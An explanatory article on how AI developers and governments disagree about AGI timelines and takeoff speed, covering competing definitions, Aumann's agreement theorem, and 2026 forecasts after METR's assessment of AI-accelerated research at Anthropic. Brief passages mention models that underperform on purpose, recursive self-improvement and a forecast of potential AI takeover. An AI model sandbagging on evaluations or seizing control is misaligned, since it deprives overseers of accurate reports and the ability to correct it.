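# Disagreement about AI timelines and takeoff among developers and states, and the sharing of information between them

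## Timelines, takeoff and the information partners can share

AI developers and governments disagree, sometimes by decades, about when transformative AI will arrive, and they also disagree about how fast AI will improve afterwards. Transformative AI is AI that would change society or the economy about as much as the industrial revolution did. Much of the public argument about dates concerns a related idea, artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches people at most or all cognitive work.

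The disagreement matters most when the parties have to decide something together, such as whether a model is safe to release or whether two rivals should both slow down. A joint risk assessment is a judgement of the danger from AI that two or more developers or governments make or act on together. The parties rarely have the same information. A developer knows what its unreleased models can do and what it plans to train next, while a government may know who is trying to steal those models. When partners state different probabilities, neither can immediately tell whether the other has evidence it lacks, uses the same words differently, or started from a different view of the world.

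### Timelines

A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level. In full, it is a probability distribution that gives, for each date, the probability that AI will have reached that level by then. "50% by 2035" gives only the median. Two forecasters can share a median of 2035 while one puts 10% on arrival by 2030 and the other 30%, and a government deciding what to have ready by 2030 should care far more about those 2030 probabilities than about the median. A forecaster may also reserve some probability for "never", and if that is more than half, the forecast has no median date.

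By comparison, "AGI by 2030" conveys little. Someone who thinks AGI 10% likely by then and wants the government to prepare can use the phrase, and so can someone who thinks it 90% likely. They may also define AGI differently. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, lists eight definitions of AGI and closely related concepts. (Language models drafted most of the review's prose and the researchers checked it.) OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that do most economically valuable work at or above human level, but leaves open what counts as "most". A stricter definition requires systems to match the best human professionals across virtually all cognitive tasks. Another scores a model against a well-educated adult in ten cognitive domains, and GPT-5 scored 57%.

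The choice of milestone changes the forecast date a great deal. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that the RAND review cites, the median date was 2047 for "high-level machine intelligence" and 2116 for the full automation of labour. The review also defines the first term in two different ways, in one place as machines that outperform people at every task and in another as machines that do most professions as well as a typical person.

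Forecasters disagree partly because they are predicting different stages of one process. Sarma and colleagues distinguish three stages: when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it; when it is deployed in widely used products; and when it begins to have measurable effects on productivity, labour markets or national security. Computer scientists mostly forecast the first and economists the third, so a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major labour impact until 2045 could both be right. The gap between stages can be long. When American factories electrified, the productivity gains came two to four decades after the first adoption. Software spreads faster (ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months), so the gap may be shorter for AI. Safety and security planning has to start from when a capability first exists, because a dangerous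 capability can do harm before it is widely deployed.

For a forecast to be usable, the forecaster also has to state the conditions it depends on. The RAND review mostly assumes that investment and scaling will continue roughly as they are now. A forecaster who expects a funding crash or a treaty will give later dates even if they agree about the technology. When the people exchanging forecasts are also the ones who will do the training, their assumptions about investment and scaling are partly descriptions of their own plans.

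### Takeoff

Takeoff is the period in which AI progresses from roughly human-level to far more capable. People who argue about its speed commonly use one of two definitions.

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom classified takeoffs by how long it would take to get from human-level machine intelligence to radical superintelligence. He called a takeoff slow if it took decades or centuries, moderate if it took months or years, and fast if it took minutes to days. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, explains the model behind these classes. The rate of improvement equals "optimisation power" (the effort going into the system) divided by "recalcitrance" (how hard the system is to improve). After a point Bostrom calls crossover, most of the effort comes from the AI itself, so each gain adds to the effort behind the next. Bostrom thought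 a fast or moderate takeoff was likely. *Superintelligence 6* finds his argument unpersuasive and identifies the step from heavy effort before crossover to explosive growth as the most controversial part.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, defined takeoff speed by economic growth. Under his definition, takeoff is slow if world output completes a doubling over some four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles (and likewise an eight-year doubling before a two-year one). Doubling in four years means growing about 19% a year. World output now grows roughly 3% a year, and even a "slow" takeoff would be faster than any growth on record. Kokotajlo, writing for the research group AI Impacts, used estimates of historical world output to check whether past doublings fit this four-to-one ratio. The only apparent violations fell between 4000 and 3000 BC and, on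 sparser records, between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginning of agriculture.

The same takeoff can be slow under one definition but not the other. Suppose AI reaches human level in 2030 and superintelligence in 2033. Bostrom would call that takeoff moderate. Christiano would call it slow if weaker systems had already doubled world output between 2027 and 2031, and the first one-year doubling began in 2033. He would call it fast if companies had deployed little AI before 2033 and output then doubled within a year.

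Researchers also disagree about whether economic output is the right measure. *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* objects both to Christiano's measure and to defining transformative AI by growth. The researcher Ajeya Cotra, for example, defines it as software that would make the world economy grow ten times as fast if everyone who could profit from it used it. Tom Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, instead measures takeoff by what AI is able to do. It uses the time from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could automate all of them.

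For partners, the practical difference is who can see the takeoff happening. Output statistics are public, though late, while ability shows up first inside the developer. The disclosure lag is the time between a new capability appearing and a partner learning of it. A six-month lag would hardly matter if takeoff lasted twenty years, but if takeoff lasted eight months, the partner would learn that it had begun when most of it was over.

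### What partners can tell one another

Capability information covers what a party's systems, released or not, can do, such as whether a model can carry out a long cyberattack unaided. Intention information covers a party's plans to train or release models, to pause, or to respond to a rival. Risk information covers incidents, estimates of danger and testing methods, such as a way to catch a model that underperforms on purpose.

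Test methods, capability results and plans differ in how risky they are to share. A good test method stays useful for a long time and reveals little about its owner's position. A capability result shows a rival how far ahead or behind it is. A plan is also sensitive, and its owner can change it at any time, so the partner who hears it has to judge how long it will hold.

Capability information is also the hardest to get from outside. Sarma and colleagues regard how much AI is speeding up AI research as the most relevant early sign of rapid gains. Developers can track this far better than outsiders could by inferring it from indirect signals, but a single developer may hesitate to share its figures for fear of competitors, regulators and bad publicity.

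What information partners exchange, and how they can use it, depends on who they are. Two developers can understand each other's technical results and can also use them to catch up. A developer knows more about its models than a government does, while the government has powers over the developer and may have intelligence about outside threats. Two governments mostly exchange what their own developers have told them or what they have found out themselves, so gaps in a developer's reports to its government also limit what that government can tell other governments.

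### Fifty per cent against ten

Suppose developer A thinks there is a 50% chance of AGI by the end of 2030, and developer B thinks there is a 10% chance. They are considering a joint delay. Each would lose 20 units by delaying, but if AGI does come by then, the delay would spare each a loss of 100. A wants the delay because it expects to save 50 units, while B expects to save only 10 and refuses.

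A and B may define the event differently. Suppose A means that a system matching people at most cognitive work exists somewhere, perhaps only inside a laboratory, while B means that such a system has visibly changed the economy. Both might think there is a 50% chance that the system exists by 2030 and, if it does, a 20% chance that it has visibly changed the economy by then. A would then forecast 50% and B 10% (0.5 × 0.2), even though they agree. Comparing definitions would remove the gap without revealing any secrets. If the danger comes from the system's existence, B should then want the delay too.

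Private information, meaning facts that one party knows and the others don't, can also lead A to estimate 50% and B 10%. Suppose both start at 10%, which is odds of 1 to 9. A then sees a result from an unreleased model that is nine times as likely if AGI is coming by 2030 as if it is not. By Bayes' rule, A multiplies the odds by nine and reaches 50%. If A shows B the result and B believes it, B also moves to 50%. Sharing information therefore closes this gap too, though sharing such a result is harder than sharing definitions.

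The parties may instead disagree because their priors differ. A prior is the probability a party assigns before it sees the evidence under discussion. Suppose A starts with a 25% probability that AGI is coming and B with about 3.6%, and both read the same published result, which is three times as likely if AGI is coming as if it is not. A moves to 50% and B to 10%, and neither has anything left to tell the other. A's odds remain nine times B's however much more evidence they share, provided they agree on how strongly each piece counts. More evidence can still bring the percentages together. Another shared result that is nine times as likely if AGI is coming would put them at 90% and 50%, and one that is 81 times as likely would put them at about 99% and 90%. But that evidence has to come from new observations, because conversation alone does not produce it. In practice, the parties often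 disagree about how strongly a benchmark score should count, which is also a difference in priors.

Real disputes mix all of this. Sarma and colleagues hold that a good deal of disagreement survives even among people with similar training, in the same organisation, looking at the same data. This is a reviewer's judgement, not an experimental result, and two colleagues have seldom read exactly the same things, but it suggests that people do have differing priors in practice. They also point out that two decision-makers who accept identical forecasts can still differ in their values, options, constraints and tolerance of risk, so agreeing on the probabilities would not settle the question of the delay.

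### Agreement by exchanging probabilities

Under some conditions, talk must end in agreement. Aumann (1976) proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* that if two people have the same prior, and their probabilities for an event are common knowledge, those probabilities are equal, even if they rest on different evidence. The probabilities are common knowledge when each person knows the other's, each knows that the other knows, and so on without end.

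The proof starts with the smallest set of possible situations that is common knowledge between the two people. This set splits into pieces that the first person can tell apart. Her probability for the event must be the same number, q₁, in every piece, or it would not be common knowledge. The event's probability across the whole set is an average over the pieces, so it is also q₁. The set also splits into pieces that the second person can tell apart, and the same reasoning gives q₂. Because the two people share a prior, the event has only one probability across the set, so q₁ = q₂. The economists Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson, quoted by Econlib, express the intuition by calling another person's opinion "a powerful summary of everything that person knows".

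An example of Aumann's shows that two people can know each other's probability for an event and still disagree. There are four equally likely situations, numbered 1 to 4, and the event happens in 1 and 4. The first person can tell only whether the situation is one of 1 and 2 or one of 3 and 4. The second can tell only whether it is 4. If the true situation is 1, the first person's probability is 1/2 and the second's is 1/3, and each can work out the other's. They can still differ because the second person thinks the situation might be 3, in which case the first would not know whether the second's probability was 1/3 or 1.

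The two now state their probabilities in turn. The first says 1/2. The second learns nothing from this, since the first would say it in every situation. The second says 1/3, which rules out situation 4. The first says 1/2 again. In situation 3 she would now know the event to be false and would say 0, so the second rules out 3 and moves to 1/2.

Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (1982) proved in *We Can't Disagree Forever* that if two people share a prior, and each has only finitely many possible pieces of information, they will reach the same probability by stating their probabilities back and forth and revising each time. But for any number of steps, there are cases in which both keep repeating their conflicting probabilities and agree only at the last step.

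The number they agree on may also differ from the one they would have reached by sharing their evidence. Suppose two people each see one of two fair coins, and the event is that the coins match. Each says 50%, so they agree at once, though pooling what they saw would tell them for certain whether the coins match. Two developers could likewise agree that a risk is moderate when their combined evidence would settle the question. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis show that such cases are rare in the mathematical sense that, with probability 1, the first exchange of estimates leads directly to the pooled answer. Roughly, this is because under almost any prior each piece of evidence leads to its own exact probability, so the other person can infer the evidence from the number. Negotiators who give rounded estimates such as "about 50%" reveal much less of their evidence.

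A probability also doesn't show how much evidence it rests on. In another of Aumann's examples, two people know nothing about a coin's bias and each toss it privately. Someone who tosses once and sees heads gives heads a 2/3 chance on the next toss, and so does someone who tosses four times and sees three heads. A listener who doesn't know how many tosses the other person made can't tell how much to change their own estimate. A developer's "50%" could likewise rest on one surprising benchmark or on two years of internal training runs.

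### Where the assumptions fail between rivals

The common prior is the assumption most open to doubt. The economist John Harsanyi argued that people who have always had the same information have no rational basis for different probabilities. Aumann was cautious about this claim. He noted that people who respect each other's opinions still disagree, which might count against Harsanyi, but he allowed that each may suspect the other of systematic bias. For example, if a developer's staff think regulators underrate exponential trends, and a regulator thinks the staff believe their own marketing, each can discount the other's forecast.

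Agreement also depends on honesty. Aumann wrote that the probabilities become common knowledge if the two people tell each other their numbers "and trust each other". Rivals can have strategic reasons to overstate, understate or keep quiet, and once B suspects this, A's "50%" is evidence about A's aims as well as about AGI. Watching the conversation does not help much. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (2023) proved in *Rational Dialogues* that almost any finite sequence of stated probabilities could be the opening of a fully rational exchange. The one exception is a sequence in which one person claims complete certainty and the other does not immediately agree. A government that read the minutes of two developers' talks therefore could not tell from the numbers alone whether a stubborn party was reasoning well.

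Each person in the theorem also knows what kinds of evidence the other might have. Aumann regarded this assumption as adding no restriction, because a full description of the world includes who learns what, but it is demanding for rivals. B would need the same prior as A over which secret training runs A might have made and which tests A might have run on them, and B may never have thought of the test that changed A's view.

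People within a developer or government, such as its chief executive, safety team and negotiators, may also hold different probabilities, and the partner receives whichever one the organisation chose to send. Finally, the date of AGI depends partly on what the parties do after they talk, whereas the event in Aumann's theorem is already true or false and discussion only reveals which. If A says 50% because it plans a very large training run, B may respond with a run of its own, which would make the 50% out of date.

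## What developers, governments and forecasting panels expect

The heads of the leading Western AI companies say that AI will match or surpass people within about one to five years. The larger surveys and panels of outside experts put comparable events in the 2040s or around 2050. The ministers who responded to the companies in 2026 gave no dates in their reported remarks. In November 2026, several independent forecasters moved their estimates to 2027 after an outside evaluator examined the pace of research inside one company.

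### The heads of the laboratories

In June 2026 the leaders of the G7 countries ended three days of talks in the French Alps with a working lunch on AI. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic joined them. *AI's most powerful bosses deliver message to world leaders* (Manthorpe, 2026), a Sky News article based on accounts from people familiar with the talks, reports that Amodei said AI models were one to two years away from being better than humans at everything. Hassabis talked about three to five years. Altman expected to have built "systems with astonishing power" in another year or two.

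These forecasts are about different things. Amodei's is extreme but checkable, since a single task that people still do better than AI would refute it. Manthorpe gives no milestone for Hassabis's forecast of three to five years. Altman's can't be tested, because "astonishing" has no clear criterion. Reportedly, none of the three gave a probability.

Amodei had been more specific in January, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. Fortune (2026) reported him as saying that AI would replace the work of all software developers within a year and reach "Nobel-level" research in several fields within two, and that half of white-collar jobs would disappear within five. Digital Watch's *The Day After AGI*, which summarises a Davos session, attributes a weaker claim about jobs to him, that half of *entry-level* white-collar jobs could disappear within one to five years. A labour ministry would plan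 differently depending on which account it read.

His main date has hardly moved. In January 2025, according to The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026), he predicted that AI would be "better than almost all humans at almost all tasks" in two or three years, or between early 2027 and early 2028. His June 2026 forecast of one to two years means mid-2027 to mid-2028, so the window moved back by about five months in the seventeen months between the forecasts. If the reports are accurate, the milestone also became slightly harder.

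Hassabis has shortened his timeline for human-level AI a lot. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026) reports that he estimated five to ten years in December 2025, around 2030 or sooner in May 2026, and two to three years in October. The far end of his range therefore moved from 2035 to 2029 in ten months. The Free Press Journal notes that news outlets disagree about some of the earlier figures. At Davos he had given AGI a 50% chance by the end of the decade and thought it might need one or two more breakthroughs.

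Hassabis defines AGI as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. He has proposed testing for it by training a system only on what people knew by 1911 and seeing whether it can derive general relativity, which Einstein reached in 1915. (Exame's *Demis Hassabis prevê IA com capacidades humanas em dois a três anos* (2026) describes the test with Einstein's discoveries of 1905 and knowledge up to 1901.) OpenAI defines AGI as AI that outperforms people across most economically valuable work. A system could do that and fail Hassabis's test, so "AGI by 2028" is a stronger claim under his definition than under OpenAI's.

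In September 2026, OpenAI's leaders were already talking as if AGI had arrived by the company's own looser standard. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reported that they and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, openly invoked AGI around the launch of the model GPT-6 Astra. In the same week, OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". Its next goal is an AI researcher by March 2028, and it says it is "making strong progress", according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). A partner can learn from this target what OpenAI intends to build and roughly when it hopes to finish, but not how likely OpenAI thinks it is to succeed, because a company can set a target that it gives only a 30% chance of meeting.

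Other statements concern the pace of research and give no date for AGI. In early November 2026 Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" a threshold in its own safety policy for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". As Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the threshold requires Anthropic to observe or expect capabilities improving at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to AI research, with AI plausibly the cause. Google co-founder Sergey Brin said in October that the company was "starting to get onto that RSI treadmill", referring to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors. Two weeks later Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors to expect further acceleration over the following twelve months. Brin's and Pichai's remarks are reported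 second-hand in *2027*, from the personal newsletter therandomarchivist.

### What government statements imply

At the G7 lunch the British prime minister, Keir Starmer, agreed that standards were urgent given the pace of progress. "If AI leaders are worried about this, politicians are worried," he said, according to Manthorpe. He gave no date, and he was worried because the developers were. If that describes the British position fairly, Britain would add no independent forecast to a joint assessment with the three companies.

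Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, said in September 2026 that America could not pause "because the Chinese won't pause". According to Axios, he added that if China pulled ahead on AI, "then nothing else matters". President Trump also disagreed with Amodei's call that month for developers to slow down.

Bessent's words are weak evidence that he expects powerful AI soon. A pause of a few months would do America little harm if powerful AI were thirty years away, so his opposition to one could suggest a shorter timeline. But he may think that a lead in AI builds up over decades, or he may simply be arguing against regulation. A government that thinks AGI is remote sees no need to slow down, and one that thinks it is two years off and fears a rival may think slowing down is too dangerous. A negotiating partner can therefore infer very little about a government's forecast from its refusal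 to pause. Bessent's remark is also no evidence of what Beijing expects, because it is an American minister's claim about Chinese intentions, and China could refuse to pause whatever date its leaders had in mind.

A government's plans are not much better evidence of what it expects than its policy is. Sarma and colleagues advise planners to prepare for near-term AGI as defence staffs prepare for a war over Taiwan, without first settling how likely it is. They suggest stating what would prompt a rethink, such as AI systems completing software projects of several weeks on their own, or substantially automating more than half of AI research. A government that took this advice could have a detailed plan for AGI in 2028 while thinking it improbable. Sarma and colleagues also note that officials have made little use of forecasts, partly because a bare "20 per cent" doesn't help them see what difference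 any decision would make.

### Surveys and panels

AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. For the fourth round, in December 2024, it wrote to 19,874 people who had published in 2023 at five leading AI conferences or in one journal. About 10% replied, and 1,580 answers remained after AI Impacts removed people it had invited by mistake. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the results, gives a median date of 2042 for high-level machine intelligence, meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people. When asked instead about the date by which every occupation could be automated, respondents gave a median of 2098. AI Impacts says it doesn't know why the two answers differ by 56 years. Machines that can do every task better and more cheaply can presumably do every job. Many respondents must therefore have answered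 from a loose impression of the question, and 2042 deserves less weight than its precision suggests.

The results were also 21 months old when AI Impacts published them in September 2026. Researchers closest to the newest systems are probably under-represented, because frontier companies now publish less at the conferences from which AI Impacts drew its list.

The researchers and the laboratories are closer together on danger. The median survey respondent gave a 10% chance that future AI causes human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power, up from 5% a year earlier. Axios reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade was above 10%. His estimate is considerably more pessimistic than the survey median, even though the percentages are similar, because the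 survey question had no ten-year limit and covered more than extinction. Two people who both answer "about 10%" to the survey question could also disagree by decades about when the danger starts.

For its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), the Forecasting Research Institute asks the same participants new forecasting questions over three years. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) describes them as leading computer scientists, industry professionals, policy researchers and economists, as well as members of the public and "superforecasters", people with an unusually accurate record of forecasting other events. Early waves included 68 economists, 119 people working on AI policy, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. Because the institute surveys the panel repeatedly, it can score their short-range answers, which is not possible with a one-off survey.

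The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about AGI in April and May 2026, in the eighth wave of its survey. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a median year of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. Its demanding definition of AGI requires AI to do better than a professional at the 90th percentile in every occupation that is mainly non-physical. The dates also assume that AGI arrives before 2100, and the median expert gave only an 80% chance that most panelists would agree by then that it existed. Taken at face value, these figures imply that experts see about a 40% chance (0.8 × 0.5) of AGI by 2050 and consider it more likely than not only by some later date.

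LEAP's panel and the AI Impacts respondents seem to expect different things, since definitions can't explain why LEAP's date is later. The AI Impacts survey asked about every task, including physical ones, which should take longer than overtaking professionals at desk work. Its respondents still gave 2042, and they answered more than a year before LEAP's panel did. LEAP's members also disagree among themselves. In an earlier paper on the panel, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that about half the variation in expert forecasts came from differences between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty. They also found that the vast majority of the panel's forecasts fell far short of what laboratory leaders were warning of.

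A newer poll gives much earlier dates. The news site Cybernews questioned 103 researchers online between 1 and 9 October 2026. It defined AGI as a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks unlike those it trained on. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 22.3% thought AGI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% in three to five, a total of 66%. Yet 52.4% thought AGI needed a fundamental discovery, so at least 18% thought this while also believing that AGI already existed or would arrive within five years. A poll of 103 people who chose to answer a news site can't show what the field believes. Opinion may have moved after the larger surveys closed, but the poll's definition of AGI is also easier to meet than LEAP's.

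Sarma and colleagues report a similar shift on Metaculus, a website where anyone can submit forecasts. Estimates for weaker and stronger forms of AGI fell from fifty years away to five years away as of 2025, or about 2030, even for versions that require robotics. Metaculus users are self-selected and can revise their forecasts whenever news arrives, so the site's estimates change faster than survey results and may follow current sentiment more closely.

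### The revisions of November 2026

On 5 November 2026 METR, a Californian nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), based on an 11-week investigation at Anthropic that used data on unreleased models. According to The Indian Express's summary, Anthropic's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, measured by a composite benchmark score (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Staff with access to the most capable internal model reported a much larger effect on their own work, saying on average that it made them about twelve times as productive.

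The finding surprised AI researchers and forecasters. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times that year, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had published estimates less than three months before. Even in its most aggressive model, AI had less than a 4% chance of speeding up progress by 1.7 times or more by November. The group interpreted METR's figures as implying such a speed-up.

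The group then changed its forecast. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), every member expects a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027. The term means roughly that a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers and rely on AI than keep a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI. Lifland's median for this had previously been around 2030. The members also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028.

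Lifland and colleagues reached these dates by several routes:

- Continuing the recent trend in AI's "research taste" (its judgement about which ideas to pursue) in a straight line gives the second half of 2027.
- Extending the trend in Anthropic's figures on how much of its research is automated gives late 2027.
- Extending the productivity gains that staff report gives mid-2028.
- Their full model, restricted to runs that match METR's estimate, has a median of February 2027. It becomes slower when they also require the runs to match a smaller speed-up in May.

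The routes agree fairly well, but most start from figures about one company, and the same investigation collected several of those figures. The group warns that it wrote the post quickly and that the modelling may contain errors. The forecast also assumes "no substantial deliberate slowdown". Developers and governments discussing a slowdown are deciding whether that assumption will hold, so for them it is a forecast of what happens if their talks fail.

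According to the blogger thezvi's summary in *Quickly, There's No Time*, Paul Christiano predicted very rapid progress very soon, with a potential AI takeover within six to twelve months, and called for a pause. Cotra wrote that if acceleration compounds, naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. Thezvi was more cautious, putting the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat below 50%, though without a slowdown he would be surprised to see nothing close to one by the end of 2028. He worried that some people were overreacting, and said that Anthropic and OpenAI had been reporting this kind of speed for months to people who didn't believe them.

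A government that counted these revised November forecasts as four or five independent opinions would be overcounting. They came within days of one report, and Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Cotra works at METR but had not seen the unredacted version, and she thanks Greenblatt, Kokotajlo and Lifland for their help or comments. Officials were hearing about the forecasts. On 19 November, Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, told readers of Nextgov, a news site on government technology, that experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as the next year.

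### The forecasts side by side

Relative dates such as "one to two years" appear here as calendar dates, counted from when the person spoke.

| Who | Event | Date or probability | When stated | Kind of source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | AI better than people at everything | Mid-2027 to mid-2028 | June 2026 | Remarks in a closed meeting, reported by Manthorpe |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | AGI with the full range of human cognitive abilities | 2028 or 2029 | October 2026 | Magazine interview, reported by Tom's Guide |
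| OpenAI | An AI researcher | March 2028 (a target) | 2026 | Company goal, reported by The Indian Express |
| AI Futures Project | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027, without a slowdown | November 2026 | Models and judgement, Lifland and colleagues |
| AI Futures Project | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 | November 2026 | The same |
| thezvi | Superhuman AI researcher | Under 50% in 2027 | November 2026 | Personal judgement, thezvi |
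| Cybernews poll, 103 researchers | AGI at the level of a well-trained person | 66% say within five years or already here | October 2026 | Small online poll, reported by Playtech |
| Metaculus users | Weaker and stronger forms of AGI | About 2030 | 2025 | Open forecasting site, reported by Sarma and colleagues |
| AI Impacts survey, 1,580 researchers | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | Median 2042 | December 2024 | Mass survey, reported by Portfolio |
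| AI Impacts survey | Every occupation can be automated | Median 2098 | December 2024 | The same |
| LEAP superforecasters | AI beats 90th-percentile professionals in all mainly non-physical jobs | Median 2047, if before 2100 | April–May 2026 | Repeated panel, Forecasting Research Institute |
| LEAP experts | The same | Median 2050, if before 2100 | April–May 2026 | The same |
| Keir Starmer, UK | None | No date; "urgent" | June 2026 | Remarks in a closed meeting, reported by Manthorpe |
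| Scott Bessent, US | None | No date; "can't pause" | September 2026 | Public remarks, reported by Axios |

The forecasts for 2027 and 2028 mostly concern AI inside a laboratory, while those from AI Impacts and LEAP concern AI that outperforms humans at every task or profession. This difference explains only part of the gap between the top and bottom of the table, because Amodei also forecasts AI that outperforms humans at everything, but for 2027 or 2028.

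### How earlier forecasts turned out

No forecast of AGI has yet been settled in a way that all the forecasters would accept. Sarma and colleagues count the shortage of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. The panels' only track record is on nearer milestones, which they have tended to expect later than they arrived.

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute gathered 80 experts and 89 superforecasters for a tournament. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, an outcome the superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6% (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025). The later misses have mostly been in the same direction, so chance is a less likely explanation, though anyone who makes many forecasts will sometimes see a 2% event happen. The institute says in another report on the panel, *What Experts and Superforecasters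 Think About the Future of AI Research*, that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of results. He sits on the LEAP panel, and his forecasts for it mostly predicted faster progress than average. He estimated that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it scored 94% by September. Most forecasters expected AI to complete three-hour tasks 80% of the time by the end of 2026, and it did so in April. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and they had $100 billion by July.

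Forecasts were furthest off on research mathematics. The median respondent in AI Impacts' December 2024 survey thought AI would not solve an unsolved problem comparable to a Millennium Prize problem (one of seven famous questions with a $1 million prize) until about 2054. The median LEAP expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. In September 2026 OpenAI said that an unreleased model had solved one. Todd, who had given only a 7% chance of such a result by the end of 2027, cautions that formal validation could take several years.

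Most of the slower forecasters expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and Todd agrees that there have been none. The panels have expected capabilities to arrive later than they did, but so far they have been about right on when those capabilities affect the economy. A finance ministry might reasonably keep listening to them, but a security agency has more reason to doubt them because it has to be ready when a dangerous capability first exists.

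Company leaders' forecasts look more or less accurate depending on the scoring method. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists prominent predictions and marks each as a hit or a miss. Five had been settled by September, and four were misses: Amodei on AI writing 90% of code by 2025, Elon Musk on AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025, Altman on AI agents joining the workforce in 2025, and the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton on the obsolescence of radiologists. Todd concludes that company leaders were only a little too optimistic, and writes that when they said something would happen in six months, assuming six to 18 months would have worked well. Both assessments can be right, because a prediction that comes true a year late counts as a miss in the ledger. The ledger also covers the most prominent claims, which are likely to be the boldest.

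Todd's correction multiplies the length of a forecast by up to three. Amodei's forecast of one to two years from June 2026 then becomes a range from mid-2027 to mid-2032, which still ends ten years before the survey's median. The correction worked for forecasts of a few months, but it may not work for a forecast of AI that beats people at everything, which may depend on problems that benchmarks don't measure.

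If forecasters use their evidence well, the direction of their next revision should be unpredictable, since they would already have allowed for anything predictable. But the AI Impacts median has moved earlier each time, from 2061 in 2016 to 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024. Hassabis's forecasts have also moved steadily earlier. Three revisions by largely different sets of respondents don't prove much, but they suggest that forecasters adjust too slowly to each surprise. A partner who hears "2042" from such a source might therefore expect the next estimate to be earlier.

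The AI Futures Project has moved its forecasts both later and earlier. Its scenario, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), used the year that the group thought most likely for AGI, though its members' medians were somewhat later. In December, the group's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than its previous model had, largely because the group now expected AI to speed up research less before that point. Eleven months later METR found that this speed-up was much larger than the new model allowed for, and the group returned to 2027. By Todd's account, events have moved at 70–90% of the scenario's pace, which makes it one of the most accurate forecasts. But it underestimated revenue, projecting $38 billion a year for the largest AI company in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

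Newspapers made these revisions look larger than they were. According to Longterm Wiki's summary of a correction by the group, *The Guardian*, *The Washington Post* and *The Independent* were among the outlets that compared the old most likely year with a new median. If a forecaster thinks AGI could come soon but might also take many decades, the most likely year falls well before the median. Comparing an old most likely year with a new median therefore shows a delay even if the forecast hasn't changed.

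Forecasters who expected fast progress have a good record mainly because of one period of about 18 months in which progress sped up. Anyone who habitually predicts early dates would have done well in that period. Their record is decent evidence against the slowest forecasts and weaker evidence that the fastest ones are right about 2027.

### What forecasters gain

Saying that AGI is near may help a chief executive attract investors, recruits and the attention of heads of government. *The Economist*, quoted by Wladawsky-Berger, suspected that some of the grandest claims have "at least one eye on marketing". According to Tom's Guide, Hassabis has acknowledged that some of his urgent language was meant to make governments, economists and the public take the technology more seriously. His forecast may still be right, but a listener can't tell how much of the move in his public dates from 2030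 to 2028 reflects a changed prediction and how much was meant to convey urgency.

At the G7 lunch, each speaker made a request along with a forecast. Amodei wanted a US-led coalition of democracies to control access to the technology. Hassabis wanted an international standards body backed by the leading laboratories. Altman wanted broad access once guardrails were in place. A short timeline helps a speaker who already has a plan, because a government that accepts "one to two years" has less time to look for alternatives.

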